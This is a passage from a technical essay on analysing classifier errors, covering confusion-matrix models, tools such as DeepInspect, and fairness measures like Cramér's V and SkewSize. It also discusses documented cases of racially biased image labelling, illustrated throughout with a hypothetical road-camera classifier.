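B labels 40 signs and 40 pedestrians "empty road", but in the model the two counts come from different mixes of similarity and bias. Signs are the class most similar to empty road, so only a mild bias is needed to account for their count. Pedestrians are less than half as similar, so most of the lopsidedness must come from bias. A's errors on these two classes are 12 and 13, and its bias ratio is 0.96.

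The last layer of a neural network gives every label a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding a constant to label $j$'s score acts like $b_j$ in the model, because it multiplies that label's probability, relative to every other label's, by the same factor on every image. The match is not exact, because a classifier returns the most probable label instead of drawing one at random.

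### Quasi-symmetry, and how the model fails

No single set of biases can produce all the bias ratios in the table. In the direct comparison, B favours "empty road" over "pedestrian" by a factor of 2.8. But B favours "empty road" over "cyclist" by only 1.4, and "pedestrian" over "cyclist" by 2.7. Dividing 2.7 by 1.4, B seems to favour "pedestrian" over "empty road" by a factor of 1.9.

The model requires the matrix to be quasi-symmetric, meaning that we can turn a symmetric matrix into it by multiplying each row and each column by a factor of its own. An equivalent condition is easier to check. For any three classes, multiply the errors going round one way and then the other way, and the products should be equal:

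$$n_{ij}\, n_{jk}\, n_{ki} = n_{ik}\, n_{kj}\, n_{ji}.$$

Multiplying B's error counts from pedestrian to cyclist to empty road and back to pedestrian gives $4 \times 10 \times 5 = 200$. Multiplying them in the other direction gives $40 \times 5 \times 30 = 6{,}000$. Some of these counts are small, but a classifier that obeyed the model would show a gap this large by chance in only about one in 6,000 tests.

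If no cell is empty, checking every set of three classes is enough, because the condition for longer loops follows. This shortcut relies on having counts. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023), which tests whether people's comparisons of similarity are compatible with symmetry, warns that judgments can pass on every set of three items and still be inconsistent across the whole collection.

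With two labels, the model can always fit the data, because it has one bias ratio and one similarity to match two error rates. With five labels, it has 4 free bias ratios and 10 similarities to match 20 error rates, which leaves 6 constraints that the data could violate. The same limit applies when we compare the model with other models. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* shows that the two models it considers make different predictions only when there are three or more categories. We therefore can't use a binary classifier's errors to show that this account of label attraction is correct. Shiina (1998), in *Mathematical Properties of the Biased Choice and Related Models*, examines the general conditions under which the model fits a matrix completely.

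Human data often violate the condition too. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce’s Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested ten published confusion matrices and concluded that the model does not apply universally, because of systematic violations of quasi-symmetry.

A failure does not make the whole analysis useless, as we can look for where the misfit is. Fitting the model to all of B's errors at once gives a chi-squared statistic of about 21.6 with 6 degrees of freedom, a clear misfit ($p$ about 0.001). Without the errors between pedestrians and cyclists, the statistic drops to about 2.9 with 5 degrees of freedom, so the other nine pairs agree well. (The second test is somewhat too kind, because we picked the pair to leave out after seeing the data.)

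| Label | Bias, all pairs | Bias, without pedestrian–cyclist errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cyclist | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Vehicle | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sign | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Empty road | 1.6 | 1.5 |

(The biases are scaled so that "vehicle" is 1.)

"Empty road" has the largest bias in both fits, so that part of the diagnosis is fairly safe. The conclusion about "pedestrian" is much less stable, because it changes from an ordinary label to the least favoured one when we leave out the pedestrian–cyclist pair. Based on the other nine pairs, we would expect the 34 mix-ups between pedestrians and cyclists to be about 9 cyclists labelled "pedestrian" and 25 pedestrians labelled "cyclist". B instead labelled 30 cyclists "pedestrian" and 4 pedestrians "cyclist". This difference comes from something particular to the pair, not from a general preference for the label "pedestrian".

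The model also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which comes from Luce's theory of choice. This means that the ratio between the probabilities of two labels does not depend on which other labels are available. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) formulates this assumption for people who choose the item most similar to a target. Each item then needs only one similarity score for a given target, whatever the other options are.

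With a classifier, we can test this directly by deleting a label and taking the highest-scoring remaining label, which requires access to the scores but no retraining. Suppose we delete "empty road" from B. The other labels in the pedestrian row are in the ratio 950 to 4 to 3 to 3, so the model predicts that all but one or so of the 40 pedestrians now labelled "empty road" would be labelled "pedestrian". But those 40 may be the images with the least visible pedestrians, and many of them could be labelled as signs instead.

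### What a lopsided pair can mean

However, similarity may itself be asymmetric, in which case the model wrongly attributes some of the asymmetry in errors to a preference for one label. Distance, darkness or a parked car can hide a bicycle and leave only a person visible, but they seldom make a bicycle appear under a pedestrian. We would therefore expect a classifier to mistake cyclists for pedestrians more often than the reverse, even if it had no preference between the labels.

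*Fitting Decision Bound Models to Identification or Categorization Data* describes a family of alternatives to the choice model. In decision bound models, each stimulus produces a somewhat variable impression, represented as a point in a perceptual space, and the observer divides that space into regions, one per answer. This is closer to how a neural network works than the choice model is, and it allows lopsided errors even when the observer has no preference for any answer.

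In this example, a classifier uses one measurement to separate two equally common classes, X and Y, and always picks the more probable class. The measurement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in X, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in Y. The boundary falls at about 1.66. About 5% of X lies above it and 12% of Y below it, so the classifier mislabels Y as X more than twice as often as it mislabels X as Y. The biased choice model would give a bias of 1.6 towards X. Yet the classifier makes as few errors as possible, and the asymmetry exists because Y is more varied.

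A bias ratio above 1 shows that the errors are lopsided but not why. The evidence for a favoured label is stronger when the same label is favoured over many different classes, as "empty road" is over all four, and when the ratios are consistent with one another. Even then, the preference might be sensible if empty roads are more common on the camera's route. Someone who can retrain the classifier could test this by using equal numbers of images of each class. If "empty road" then loses its advantage, class frequency was the cause. If the advantage stays, the variety within the classes becomes a better explanation.

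Arino and Kikuta measure how much two classes resemble each other with ClassSim, the average of the two misclassification rates. They designed it to approximate the overlap between the distributions of the two classes' images. This overlap has two parts, the images of each class that lie where the other is more probable. In the example with X and Y, the parts are 5% and 12%, and their average doesn't show which is larger. ClassSim also rises with bias. Its value of 0.0225 for pedestrians and empty road is about one and a half times the similarity in the biased choice model, because the ordinary average of a large and a small number is higher than their geometric mean.

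### Finding confusable classes inside the network

Comparing two cells of a confusion matrix requires errors in both, which is rare when there are many labels. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes about 5,000 errors on ImageNet's validation images, but the matrix has 999,000 off-diagonal cells, so more than 99% of them are empty. Several research groups have tried to avoid this problem by measuring how close classes are to each other inside the network.

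An early tool of this kind is DeepInspect, which Tian and colleagues built for a customer who can look inside a network but has no correct labels for the images. It groups the images by the label the network returned. A neuron counts as active on an image if its output exceeds 0.5, and for each label $a$ DeepInspect records the share of images that activate each neuron, $P(N_i \mid a)$. The distance between two labels is the ordinary Euclidean distance between these lists of shares:

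$$\Delta(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(P(N_i \mid a) - P(N_i \mid b)\big)^2}.$$

A small distance suggests that the network separates the two classes poorly. By default, DeepInspect flags every pair whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the mean.

A second score measures what Tian and colleagues call bias, a difference in how the network treats two classes $a$ and $b$ in relation to a third class $c$:

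$$\frac{|d_a - d_b|}{d_a + d_b},$$

where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the distances from $c$ to $a$ and from $c$ to $b$. If these are 2 and 6, the score is 0.5, and if they are equal it is 0. In one network, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the network often labelled a man with a baby "woman". DeepInspect averages the score over the third classes, leaving out those that are far from both $a$ and $b$, and flags pairs more than one standard deviation above the mean.

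Tian and colleagues checked the flags against the networks' real errors on labelled test images. For classifiers that give one label per image, the true confusion of a pair is the average of its two misclassification rates, which is the same quantity as ClassSim. For networks that can give several labels, it is the average rate at which the network outputs both labels when only one of the objects is present. A pair counts as truly confused if its value is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In COCO, a collection of photographs of 80 kinds of everyday objects, 178 of the 3,160 pairs met this standard. The true bias between $a$ and $b$ is the difference between the confusion of $a$ with $c$ and the confusion of $b$ with $c$, averaged over the third classes $c$, and the same cutoff rule applies. Because these cutoffs are relative, even a very accurate network will usually have some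 "truly confused" pairs.

The paper's summary gives an average precision of 72.6% for confusion and 66.8% for bias, where precision is the share of flagged pairs that were truly confused or biased. Those averages match the results for five settings when DeepInspect reports only the top 1% of pairs. At the default cut-off, precision is considerably lower:

| Dataset | Confusion, default | Confusion, top 1% | Bias, default | Bias, top 1% |
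|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 35% | 100% | 47% | 75% |
| COCO with gender labels | 33% | 100% | 40% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 26% | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| imSitu (pictures of activities) | 45% | 62% | 57% | 84% |

Flagging pairs at random would do much worse, with about 6% precision for confusion on COCO and 1% on ImageNet. But the strict cut-off finds only 17% of the confused pairs on each dataset. On ImageNet, a simpler method that compares the weights of the network's last layer also found more confusions in the top 1% than DeepInspect did, 1,591 against 1,073 out of 4,995 pairs. This is disappointing because ImageNet is where a substitute for the confusion matrix would help most.

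DeepInspect's results on COCO are also a little easier to get than they look. A COCO picture can have several labels, so one picture of a desk can count towards both "mouse" and "keyboard". The activation shares for the two labels are then computed from many of the same images, which makes them more similar. On the training data, Tian and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between how often two labels occur together and DeepInspect's confusion score.

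A more basic problem for the question about "empty road" is that neither the tool nor the standard used to check it reflects the direction of an error, because distance and the average of two error rates are both symmetric. If we reversed all of B's errors, it would label 40 empty roads "pedestrian" and only 5 pedestrians "empty road". Every label would then receive exactly 50 errors, so none would attract more than its share, but all the true confusion and bias values would stay the same.

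The bias score can also be high for harmless reasons. One of the highest in ImageNet was between "Eskimo dog" and "rapeseed", with "Siberian husky" as the third class. Tian and colleagues point out that the network confuses the two dogs but doesn't confuse a husky with a field of rapeseed. The score measures how much more one of the classes $a$ and $b$ resembles $c$ than the other does. That difference is a fault only if $a$ and $b$ ought to be equally close to $c$, as men and women ought to be to a baby.

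DeepInspect is more useful for finding where a network needs better data. Three networks trained to resist deliberately manipulated inputs all confused cats with dogs, birds with deer, and cars with trucks, so Tian and colleagues suspected the networks' shared training data. In a preliminary trial on COCO, they added 105 web images, each showing one object from a confused pair without the other, and retrained the network. The rate at which it predicted both a baseball bat and a glove when only one was present fell from 0.23 to 0.16. For refrigerators and ovens, the rate fell from 0.14 to 0.10.

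### Distances between outputs

In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) use the network's final probabilities instead of its neurons, and record which class was mistaken for which. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it reached 98.46% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. To test it under difficult conditions, they altered copies of these images with 12 kinds of disturbance, such as fog, blur and noise, each at 10 strengths, for a total of 1.21 million images including the originals. Average accuracy fell from 97.6% at the weakest level to 48.8% at the strongest.

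The method first finds a typical output, or centroid, for each digit. It averages the probabilities that the network gives to correctly classified training images of that digit, then adjusts the ten averages with a standard clustering algorithm. The centroid for 7 lies close to the output with all the probability on 7. For each true digit $y$ and each other digit $c$, the method then finds the single image of $y$ whose output comes nearest to the centroid of $c$:

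$$D_{y,c} = \min_{x \in X_y} d\big(f(x), \mu_c\big),$$

where $X_y$ is the set of test images of digit $y$, $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, and $\mu_c$ is the centroid. Finally it takes the reciprocal of each distance and divides by the row total:

$$L_{y,c} = \frac{1/D_{y,c}}{\sum_{k \neq y} 1/D_{y,k}}.$$

Sikar and colleagues call $L_{y,c}$ a misclassification likelihood, but it isn't a probability of misclassification. Each row adds up to 1 whatever the error rate, so even a network that made no errors would have a full set of likelihoods. It also isn't a distribution of wrong labels, because its calculation doesn't count errors.

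One image can change the matrix a lot. Suppose that, for a road-camera classifier, the pedestrian image nearest to the "empty road" centroid is at a distance of 0.01, and the nearest ones to the "cyclist", "vehicle" and "sign" centroids are at 0.1. The reciprocals are 100, 10, 10 and 10, so the "empty road" cell is 77% and the others are 8% each. Now add one foggy pedestrian that the classifier labels "sign" with great confidence, at a distance of 0.001 from the "sign" centroid. The "sign" cell rises to 89% and the "empty road" cell falls to 9%, even if the classifier labelled 40 pedestrians "empty road" and only this one "sign".

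More test images make this worse, because adding images can lower a minimum but never raise it. With 1.21 million images, many of them badly distorted, almost every cell is likely to contain an extreme case.

The new matrix partly agrees with the ordinary confusion matrix, since 2 is a frequent wrong label for images of 7 in both. But the most common error on the undisturbed test images is a 9 labelled "7", and the new matrix doesn't have a high value in that cell. Sikar and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the much larger set of images behind their matrix. Disturbed images may produce different errors, but using a single nearest image could cause the same disagreement even if the errors didn't change. Sikar and colleagues compared their matrix with a confusion matrix for the original 10,000 images. A confusion matrix for all 1.21 million images, whose true digits they also knew,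 would separate the two explanations.

The method does give a value for errors that never occurred in the test, which Sikar and colleagues consider one of its advantages. A safer way to get such values is to average the probabilities that the network gives to each label over all images of a class, because no single image can dominate the result. But these averages are only as accurate as the network's probabilities, and they will understate the errors of a network that is often confidently wrong.

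### How small a change leads to one particular label

A different approach measures how much an image must change before the classifier could return a particular wrong label. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues call this one-to-one verification, as opposed to one-to-any verification, where any wrong label counts. For a given image and target label, they look for the largest $\varepsilon$ for which no change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel can produce that label. A verification program either proves that no such change exists or finds one, and a search over values of $\varepsilon$ locates the limit to a resolution of 0.002.

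They applied this to three MNIST networks, using 100 test and 100 training images of the digit 9, excluding those a network already misclassified. The limits depended on the target digit. On the test images, the distributions of limits differed at the 5% significance level for about 85% of pairs of target digits. The limits for the same target also differed between networks. But the statistical test assumes separate samples, and all the targets share the same images of 9, so the exact proportion is not reliable.

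This measure has a direction, unlike the distance in DeepInspect, since turning a 9 into a 7 may need a smaller change than turning a 7 into a 9. If images of every other class needed only a small change to be labelled "empty road", while images of empty road needed a large change to get any other label, that would be strong evidence that the "empty road" label attracts errors. Doing this for ten classes means checking 90 ordered pairs, and Bosman and colleagues used only one original class, partly because of the computing time. They allowed up to an hour for each query, on networks that are tiny by current standards.

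Verification also tests different changes from those a road camera encounters. It looks for the worst possible small change to an image, while fog and darkness cause large changes that nobody has chosen to produce a particular error. So a label can be easy to reach by careful manipulation and still be a rare mistake.

### Dividing a classifier's uncertainty among the labels

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) try to show which labels are in doubt for a single image. They start from classifiers that produce many slightly different predictions for the same input, for example by drawing the network's weights at random from a range of plausible values. Disagreement among these predictions reflects uncertainty that more data might reduce. It is usually measured by mutual information, a single number per image that doesn't show whether the doubt is between two harmless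 labels or between a harmless and a dangerous one.

Toure and Stephens split it up. If $\mu_k$ is the average probability of label $k$ over the predictions, and $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance, the contribution of label $k$ is

$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k},$$

and the contributions add up approximately to the mutual information. The formula comes from a second-order approximation of the entropy. Dividing by $\mu_k$ corrects a problem with using the variance alone, which is necessarily tiny for a label whose average probability is close to 0, even if the predictions disagree about it as much as they can.

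For a foggy image, half of the predictions might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "empty road" 0.05, while the other half give 0.5 and 0.45. The remaining labels stay at 0.05 in total. Both probabilities have a variance of 0.04, but their averages are 0.7 and 0.25, so the contributions are 0.03 for "pedestrian" and 0.08 for "empty road". These add up to 0.11, while the exact mutual information is 0.12. The approximation gets worse when the predictions for a label are skewed, and Toure and Stephens check for this by comparing the size of the next term with $C_k$. In their experiments, they treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning.

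They also measure confusion between pairs. Whenever the probability of "pedestrian" drops in the example, that of "empty road" rises by the same amount, so the network's uncertainty is between these two labels in particular. To score this, they multiply $\sqrt{C_i C_j}$ by the strength of the negative correlation and sum over all pairs of one safe and one critical class, so uncertainty between two safe classes doesn't count.

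The main test used 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic damage, and let the classifier pass the most doubtful cases to a doctor. The harmful error is to label a serious case as mild. Choosing which cases to pass on by the contributions of the serious grades reduced the risk among the remaining cases by 34.7% compared with choosing by mutual information, and by 56.2% compared with choosing by variance. Toure and Stephens add that the way the classifier produces its varied predictions mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

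This helps with images on which a classifier's predictions disagree, and it needs no correct labels for them. It would miss a wrong label that all the predictions favour. If all of B's predictions for a foggy pedestrian put 99% on "empty road", every $C_k$ is close to 0 and the image would stay with the classifier. Finding out whether most of B's 40 errors are of this kind requires labelled images of pedestrians and the same errors that went into the confusion matrix.

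## Wrong labels that depend on an attribute of the input

Some of the pedestrians that B mislabels may be more likely than others to receive the label "empty road". Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 pedestrian images show a road by day and 600 show one at night. B mislabels 20 of the day images and 30 of the night images, so its accuracy is 95% on both. The wrong labels differ, however:

| Errors on pedestrians | C | V | S | E | Total |
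|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Half of the daytime errors and all of the nighttime errors are "empty road". Similarly, the wrong label depends on the doctor's gender in the example from Albuquerque and colleagues, which has women doctors labelled "nurse" and men doctors labelled "surgeon".

### Contingency tables and Cramér's V

A contingency table counts how often each value of one variable occurs together with each value of another, here time of day and wrong label. If time of day made no difference, we would expect each cell to hold its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For "empty road" by day that is 20 × 40 / 50 = 16, against the 10 observed. Applying the chi-squared formula to all eight cells, with these expected counts, gives 18.75. Cramér's V removes the statistic's dependence on the number of errors:

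$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \,\min(r-1,\; k-1)}},$$

where $n$ is the total count, $r$ the number of rows and $k$ the number of columns. V is 0 when both groups have the same wrong-label distribution. With two groups, it is 1 when they have no wrong label in common. For B it is $\sqrt{18.75/50}$, or about 0.61. (Albuquerque and colleagues print a formula that divides by "the number of degrees of freedom". For this table the chi-squared test has 3 of those, which would give 0.35, but their code uses the standard denominator above.)

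Six of the eight cells have expected counts below 5, the usual minimum for the chi-squared approximation, so an exact test is safer. The test keeps the totals fixed and counts every way to choose which 20 of the 50 errors happened by day. Of the roughly 47 trillion ways, only 848 million put all ten errors on the rarer labels in the day row. None of the others is as extreme, so the p-value is about 0.00002. The approximation gives 0.0003, which is too high, though its p-value for the five-error row earlier was too low.

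Chance also raises V above 0. If we shuffled the day and night tags among B's 50 errors, V would average roughly 0.2. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) use a similar check in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*. They take a model that compares images with text and measure how closely it associates 220 photographs of faces with 150 statements about occupations and activities. They then swap the gender labels to see how much association would appear if gender made no difference.

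### Errors only, or all predictions

Albuquerque and colleagues compute V from all predictions for a true class, including correct ones. For B's pedestrians, this adds 380 correct predictions by day and 570 at night. These equal the expected counts, so chi-squared stays at 18.75, but $n$ rises from 50 to 1,000 and V falls from 0.61 to 0.14. In general, if two groups have the same error rate $\varepsilon$, V on all predictions is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times V on the errors alone. Albuquerque and colleagues call values from 0.1 to 0.3 small and values above 0.5 large, so including the correct predictions changes the effect from large to small.

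Including correct predictions in V can also create an effect when both groups' errors have the same proportions of each wrong label. For example, a classifier might mislabel 5 of the 400 day pedestrians and 45 of the 600 night pedestrians, with 80% of the errors "empty road" and 20% "cyclist" at both times. V is then 0 on the errors but 0.14 on all predictions, the same as B's, and the 0.14 comes entirely from the accuracy gap. It is better to report the accuracy gap and the errors-only V separately.

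### SkewSize

Albuquerque and colleagues tested V on dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes. They removed all green examples of one of the three shapes from the training data, trained a network, and tested it on a set that still included them. V was about 0.70 for the affected shape and at most 0.03 for the others, whichever shape they chose. When they reduced the number of green training examples of one shape from 5,000 to 2,000 to none, its V rose from 0.25 to 0.49 to 0.70.

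So V identified the affected class and rose with the strength of the bias. But the experiment hardly tests whether V detects differences in the wrong labels. Accuracy fell to about 89%, or eight ninths, as we would expect if the network mislabelled nearly every green example of the affected shape and little else. In that case V would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, regardless of how the errors were split between the two wrong labels. Albuquerque and colleagues chose a bias that accuracy also reveals so that they could check V against accuracy.

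To compare whole models, they combine the values $V_1, \dots, V_m$ of the $m$ classes into one number, SkewSize, which is the skewness of their distribution:

$$\text{SkewSize} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (V_i - \bar{V})^3}{\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (V_i - \bar{V})^2\right]^{3/2}}.$$

It is positive when most classes have a low V and a few have a high one, and Albuquerque and colleagues treat higher values as better. (Their printed formula lacks the $1/m$ factors and could never exceed 1. Some of their results do, so these must come from their code, which uses the ordinary skewness.)

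The ImageNet test used generated pictures of 200 classes against 23 backgrounds, with 200 pictures for each combination. SkewSize showed no clear relation to accuracy, worst-group accuracy or the accuracy gap, and it differed between two models that scored about the same on those measures. One network was similarly accurate on blue socks and on socks on a road, but when it mislabeled socks on a road, it tended to call them "running shoes". The network seems to have learned to associate roads with running shoes, though the generator may also have sometimes drawn shoes when asked for a sock on a road.

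They then asked three BLIP-2 models, which give free-text answers to questions about images, for the occupations of people in generated pictures. The table gives results for one model. The last column is an estimate of V on the errors alone, obtained by dividing by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This is reasonable here because the accuracy gaps are tiny.

| Occupation | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | V, all predictions | V, errors only (estimate) |
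|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 80% | 0.006 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Biologist | 15% | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Veterinarian | 79% | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The published values for writers and biologists are nearly equal, but the wrong labels seem to depend much more on gender for writers.

| SkewSize for | BLIP2-2.7B | BLIP2-6.7B | BLIP2-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 occupations | 0.233 | −0.045 | 0.599 |
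| 273 sports | 1.205 | 0.360 | 1.255 |

Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that larger models seem more biased and that instruction tuning (training a language model to follow instructions) seems to reduce the bias. Each conclusion is based on very few models. BLIP2-FlanT5 is also built on a different language model from the other two, so the tuning may not be the cause of the reduction.

Skewness is a questionable way to combine the values, because it doesn't change when we add the same amount to all of them or multiply them all by the same positive factor. Consider three models with five classes each:

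| Model | V in four classes | V in the fifth class | SkewSize |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.5 |

X and Y get the same score, although Y is far more biased in every class. Z is less biased than Y in every class but scores much worse. If V were exactly 0.9 in every class, SkewSize would be undefined.

The paper's appendices don't address this. They show that the three BLIP-2 models rank in the same order when the minimum expected count varies from 2 to 6, and when synonyms such as "lawyer" and "attorney" count as one answer. The minimum count is a problem for classifiers with few errors. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest dropping labels with an expected count below 5 to reduce noise. For B's pedestrians, this removes "cyclist", "vehicle" and "sign", and V on all predictions falls from 0.14 to 0.06. Their code also leaves out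 classes without errors instead of counting them as 0.

The larger model also had more classes with a V above 0.3, which further supports the finding about model size. A count like this, or the average V, would distinguish X from Y.

### Equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a widely used fairness criterion, equalised odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A binary classifier meets it if every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. With two labels, these rates cover every kind of error, because each class has only one wrong label. Researchers have extended the criterion to more labels in different ways.

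Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, require every group to have the same confusion matrix, expressed as rates. B fails because it labels 2.5% of day pedestrians and 5% of night pedestrians "empty road". *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) calls this the term-by-term version. It also describes a looser, classwise version, which compares the accuracy on each class and the overall rate at which each label is wrongly given across groups, so one kind of error can offset another. For example, a classifier could label women doctors "nurse" and still pass if it gave the same label to enough men from other occupations.

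A common shortcut is to split the task into binary ones, such as "pedestrian or not". B then looks fair to night pedestrians, because its error rate is 5% both by day and by night. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, criticise this approach for hiding different error profiles, and treat equality on and off the diagonal of the confusion matrix as separate requirements. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it. A provider could therefore choose a metric by which B looks fair.

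The binary version can still suggest which class the wrong labels went to, which V cannot. When Albuquerque and colleagues removed the green examples of the first dSprites shape, V was 0.71 for that shape and near 0 for the others. The equalised-odds gap was 0.04 for the first shape, 0.48 for the second and 0.20 for the third, which suggests that most of the errors went to the second shape. Albuquerque and colleagues see it as a weakness that the gap does not show which class caused the problem.

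Sabato and colleagues also measure how far a classifier is from meeting the criterion by the fraction of people it treats differently from some common baseline. For B's pedestrians this fraction is at most 2.5%, because the day and night rows overlap by 97.5%. It mostly reflects correct answers, as V does when computed on all predictions.

### Associations without true labels

All of these measures need the true class of each image, which takes a lot of work to collect when there are thousands of labels. Sabato and colleagues show how to put a lower bound on a mixture of error and unfairness using only the true and predicted share of each label in each group. If 20% of night images show an empty road and the classifier returns "empty road" for 24%, at least 4% of its night labels must be wrong, and more could be, because errors that cancel out don't change these shares.

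Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, do without true labels altogether. They ask how much more strongly a label $y$ goes with one identity label, such as "woman" ($x_1$), than with another, such as "man" ($x_2$), and call the difference the association gap. The simplest version subtracts the shares, $p(y \mid x_1) - p(y \mid x_2)$, and is known as the demographic parity gap. Another uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two labels occur together with how often they would by chance. Its gap reduces to the logarithm of a ratio:

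$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x_1)}{p(y \mid x_2)}.$$

A third version, normalised PMI, first divides each association by $-\ln p(x, y)$, where $p(x,y)$ is the share of images with both labels.

The choice matters a great deal. Aka and colleagues ranked the labels of Open Images, a collection with nearly 20,000 of them, by each gap:

| Measure | Image counts of the 100 top-ranked labels | Examples skewed towards "woman" |
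|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 6,104 to 785,045 | Happiness, Fashion |
| PMI | 15 to 10,551 | Treggings, Boho-chic |
| Normalised PMI | 34 to 270,748 | Long Hair, Boho-chic |

PMI favours rare labels because small counts produce extreme ratios. If "woman" and "man" are equally common, a label that occurs with eight women and one man has a PMI gap of 2.1, and a second man would reduce the gap to 1.4. Aka and colleagues prefer normalised PMI because it picks out both common and rare labels.

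However, an association gap is not evidence of error. If 30% of night images and 15% of day images show an empty road, a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 15 percentage points. Many of the "mascara" labels on pictures of women are presumably correct. The method produces a list of labels to check, and someone still has to look at the images to find out whether those labels are wrong.

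### Labels that are wrong for any person

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that the new Google Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that the app had labelled other pictures of his correctly, including his brother's graduation. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that Google told the broadcaster it was "appalled".

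The app made other mistakes about species. The BBC mentions dogs tagged as horses, and in ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) the Google executive Yonatan Zunger says the company had had problems with people of all races being labelled as dogs. These mistakes all count equally in an error rate, but the label "gorilla" did special harm when applied to black people because it repeats an old racist insult.

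Google responded by removing the label, which prevents one specific error but doesn't make the classifier any better at recognising faces. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, while "baboon" and "orangutan" worked. Some of the apes turned up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reports that searches for baboons and orangutans by then failed too. Google said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Two former employees blamed the original mistake on too few photographs of Black people in the training data.

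Researchers have since tested for this kind of error systematically. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which can choose among any labels the tester writes down. The test used FairFace, a set of face photographs whose race labels are annotators' judgements from appearance. The label list had 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels such as "thief", and four non-human labels such as "gorilla". *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) gives the results by race. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.4% of Black faces and non-human labels to 14.4%, a total of 30.8%. For one other group the total was almost the same, 30.4%, but 24.9% were crime-related and 5.5% non-human. Non-human labels therefore made up 47% of these harmful labels for Black faces and 18% for the other group. If the two groups had equally many images,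 V on these errors would be about 0.31.

Such results depend on the label list and the model. Adding the label "child" sharply reduced the harmful labels for people under 20, who had received more of them than older people. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) found that another version of CLIP gave non-human labels to at most 0.2% of any group.

Higher general accuracy doesn't guarantee less biased errors. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared CLIP-type models trained on 400 million and 2 billion examples. It tested them on 597 face photographs, with "human being" and seven offensive terms as the possible labels. With more training data, accuracy on ImageNet rose, but the average probability of "criminal" for Black men also rose, from 0.22 to 0.65.

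Recent models still show associations of this kind. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tested models that pick out the part of an image matching a phrase. The models picked Black faces more often for crime words than for occupation words, by 0.047 on FairFace (interval 0.017 to 0.080). The words "criminal", "thief" and "terrorist" never occurred in the 2.3 million phrases used to train the released model for this task, so the association probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier stage of training.

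*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) had five models choose likely occupations for faces. Asking the models for reasons reduced the most extreme associations but left the overall pattern similar. One model cited "smiling" as a reason to label a man "engineer" and a woman "homemaker". A face doesn't reveal a person's occupation, so these choices show associations but can't be used to calculate an error rate.

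The wrong label sometimes does not depend on an attribute even when we might expect it to. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on over 800 pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When pressed to answer, the models tended to answer "male" even for occupations stereotyped as female, although their internal activity often leaned towards "female". This is closer to label attraction than to class association, and a low V across occupations would not mean that it is harmless.

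### Finding the attribute and testing its effect

V can be calculated only if someone has recorded the attribute. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for finding attributes that nobody has recorded. A user compares misclassified images and looks for something they share, such as a grass background behind cats labelled "dog". The user then marks examples of it, and the program measures how strongly it is associated with each class. People who search through errors will usually find some pattern, so a suspected attribute needs testing on images other than the ones that suggested it.

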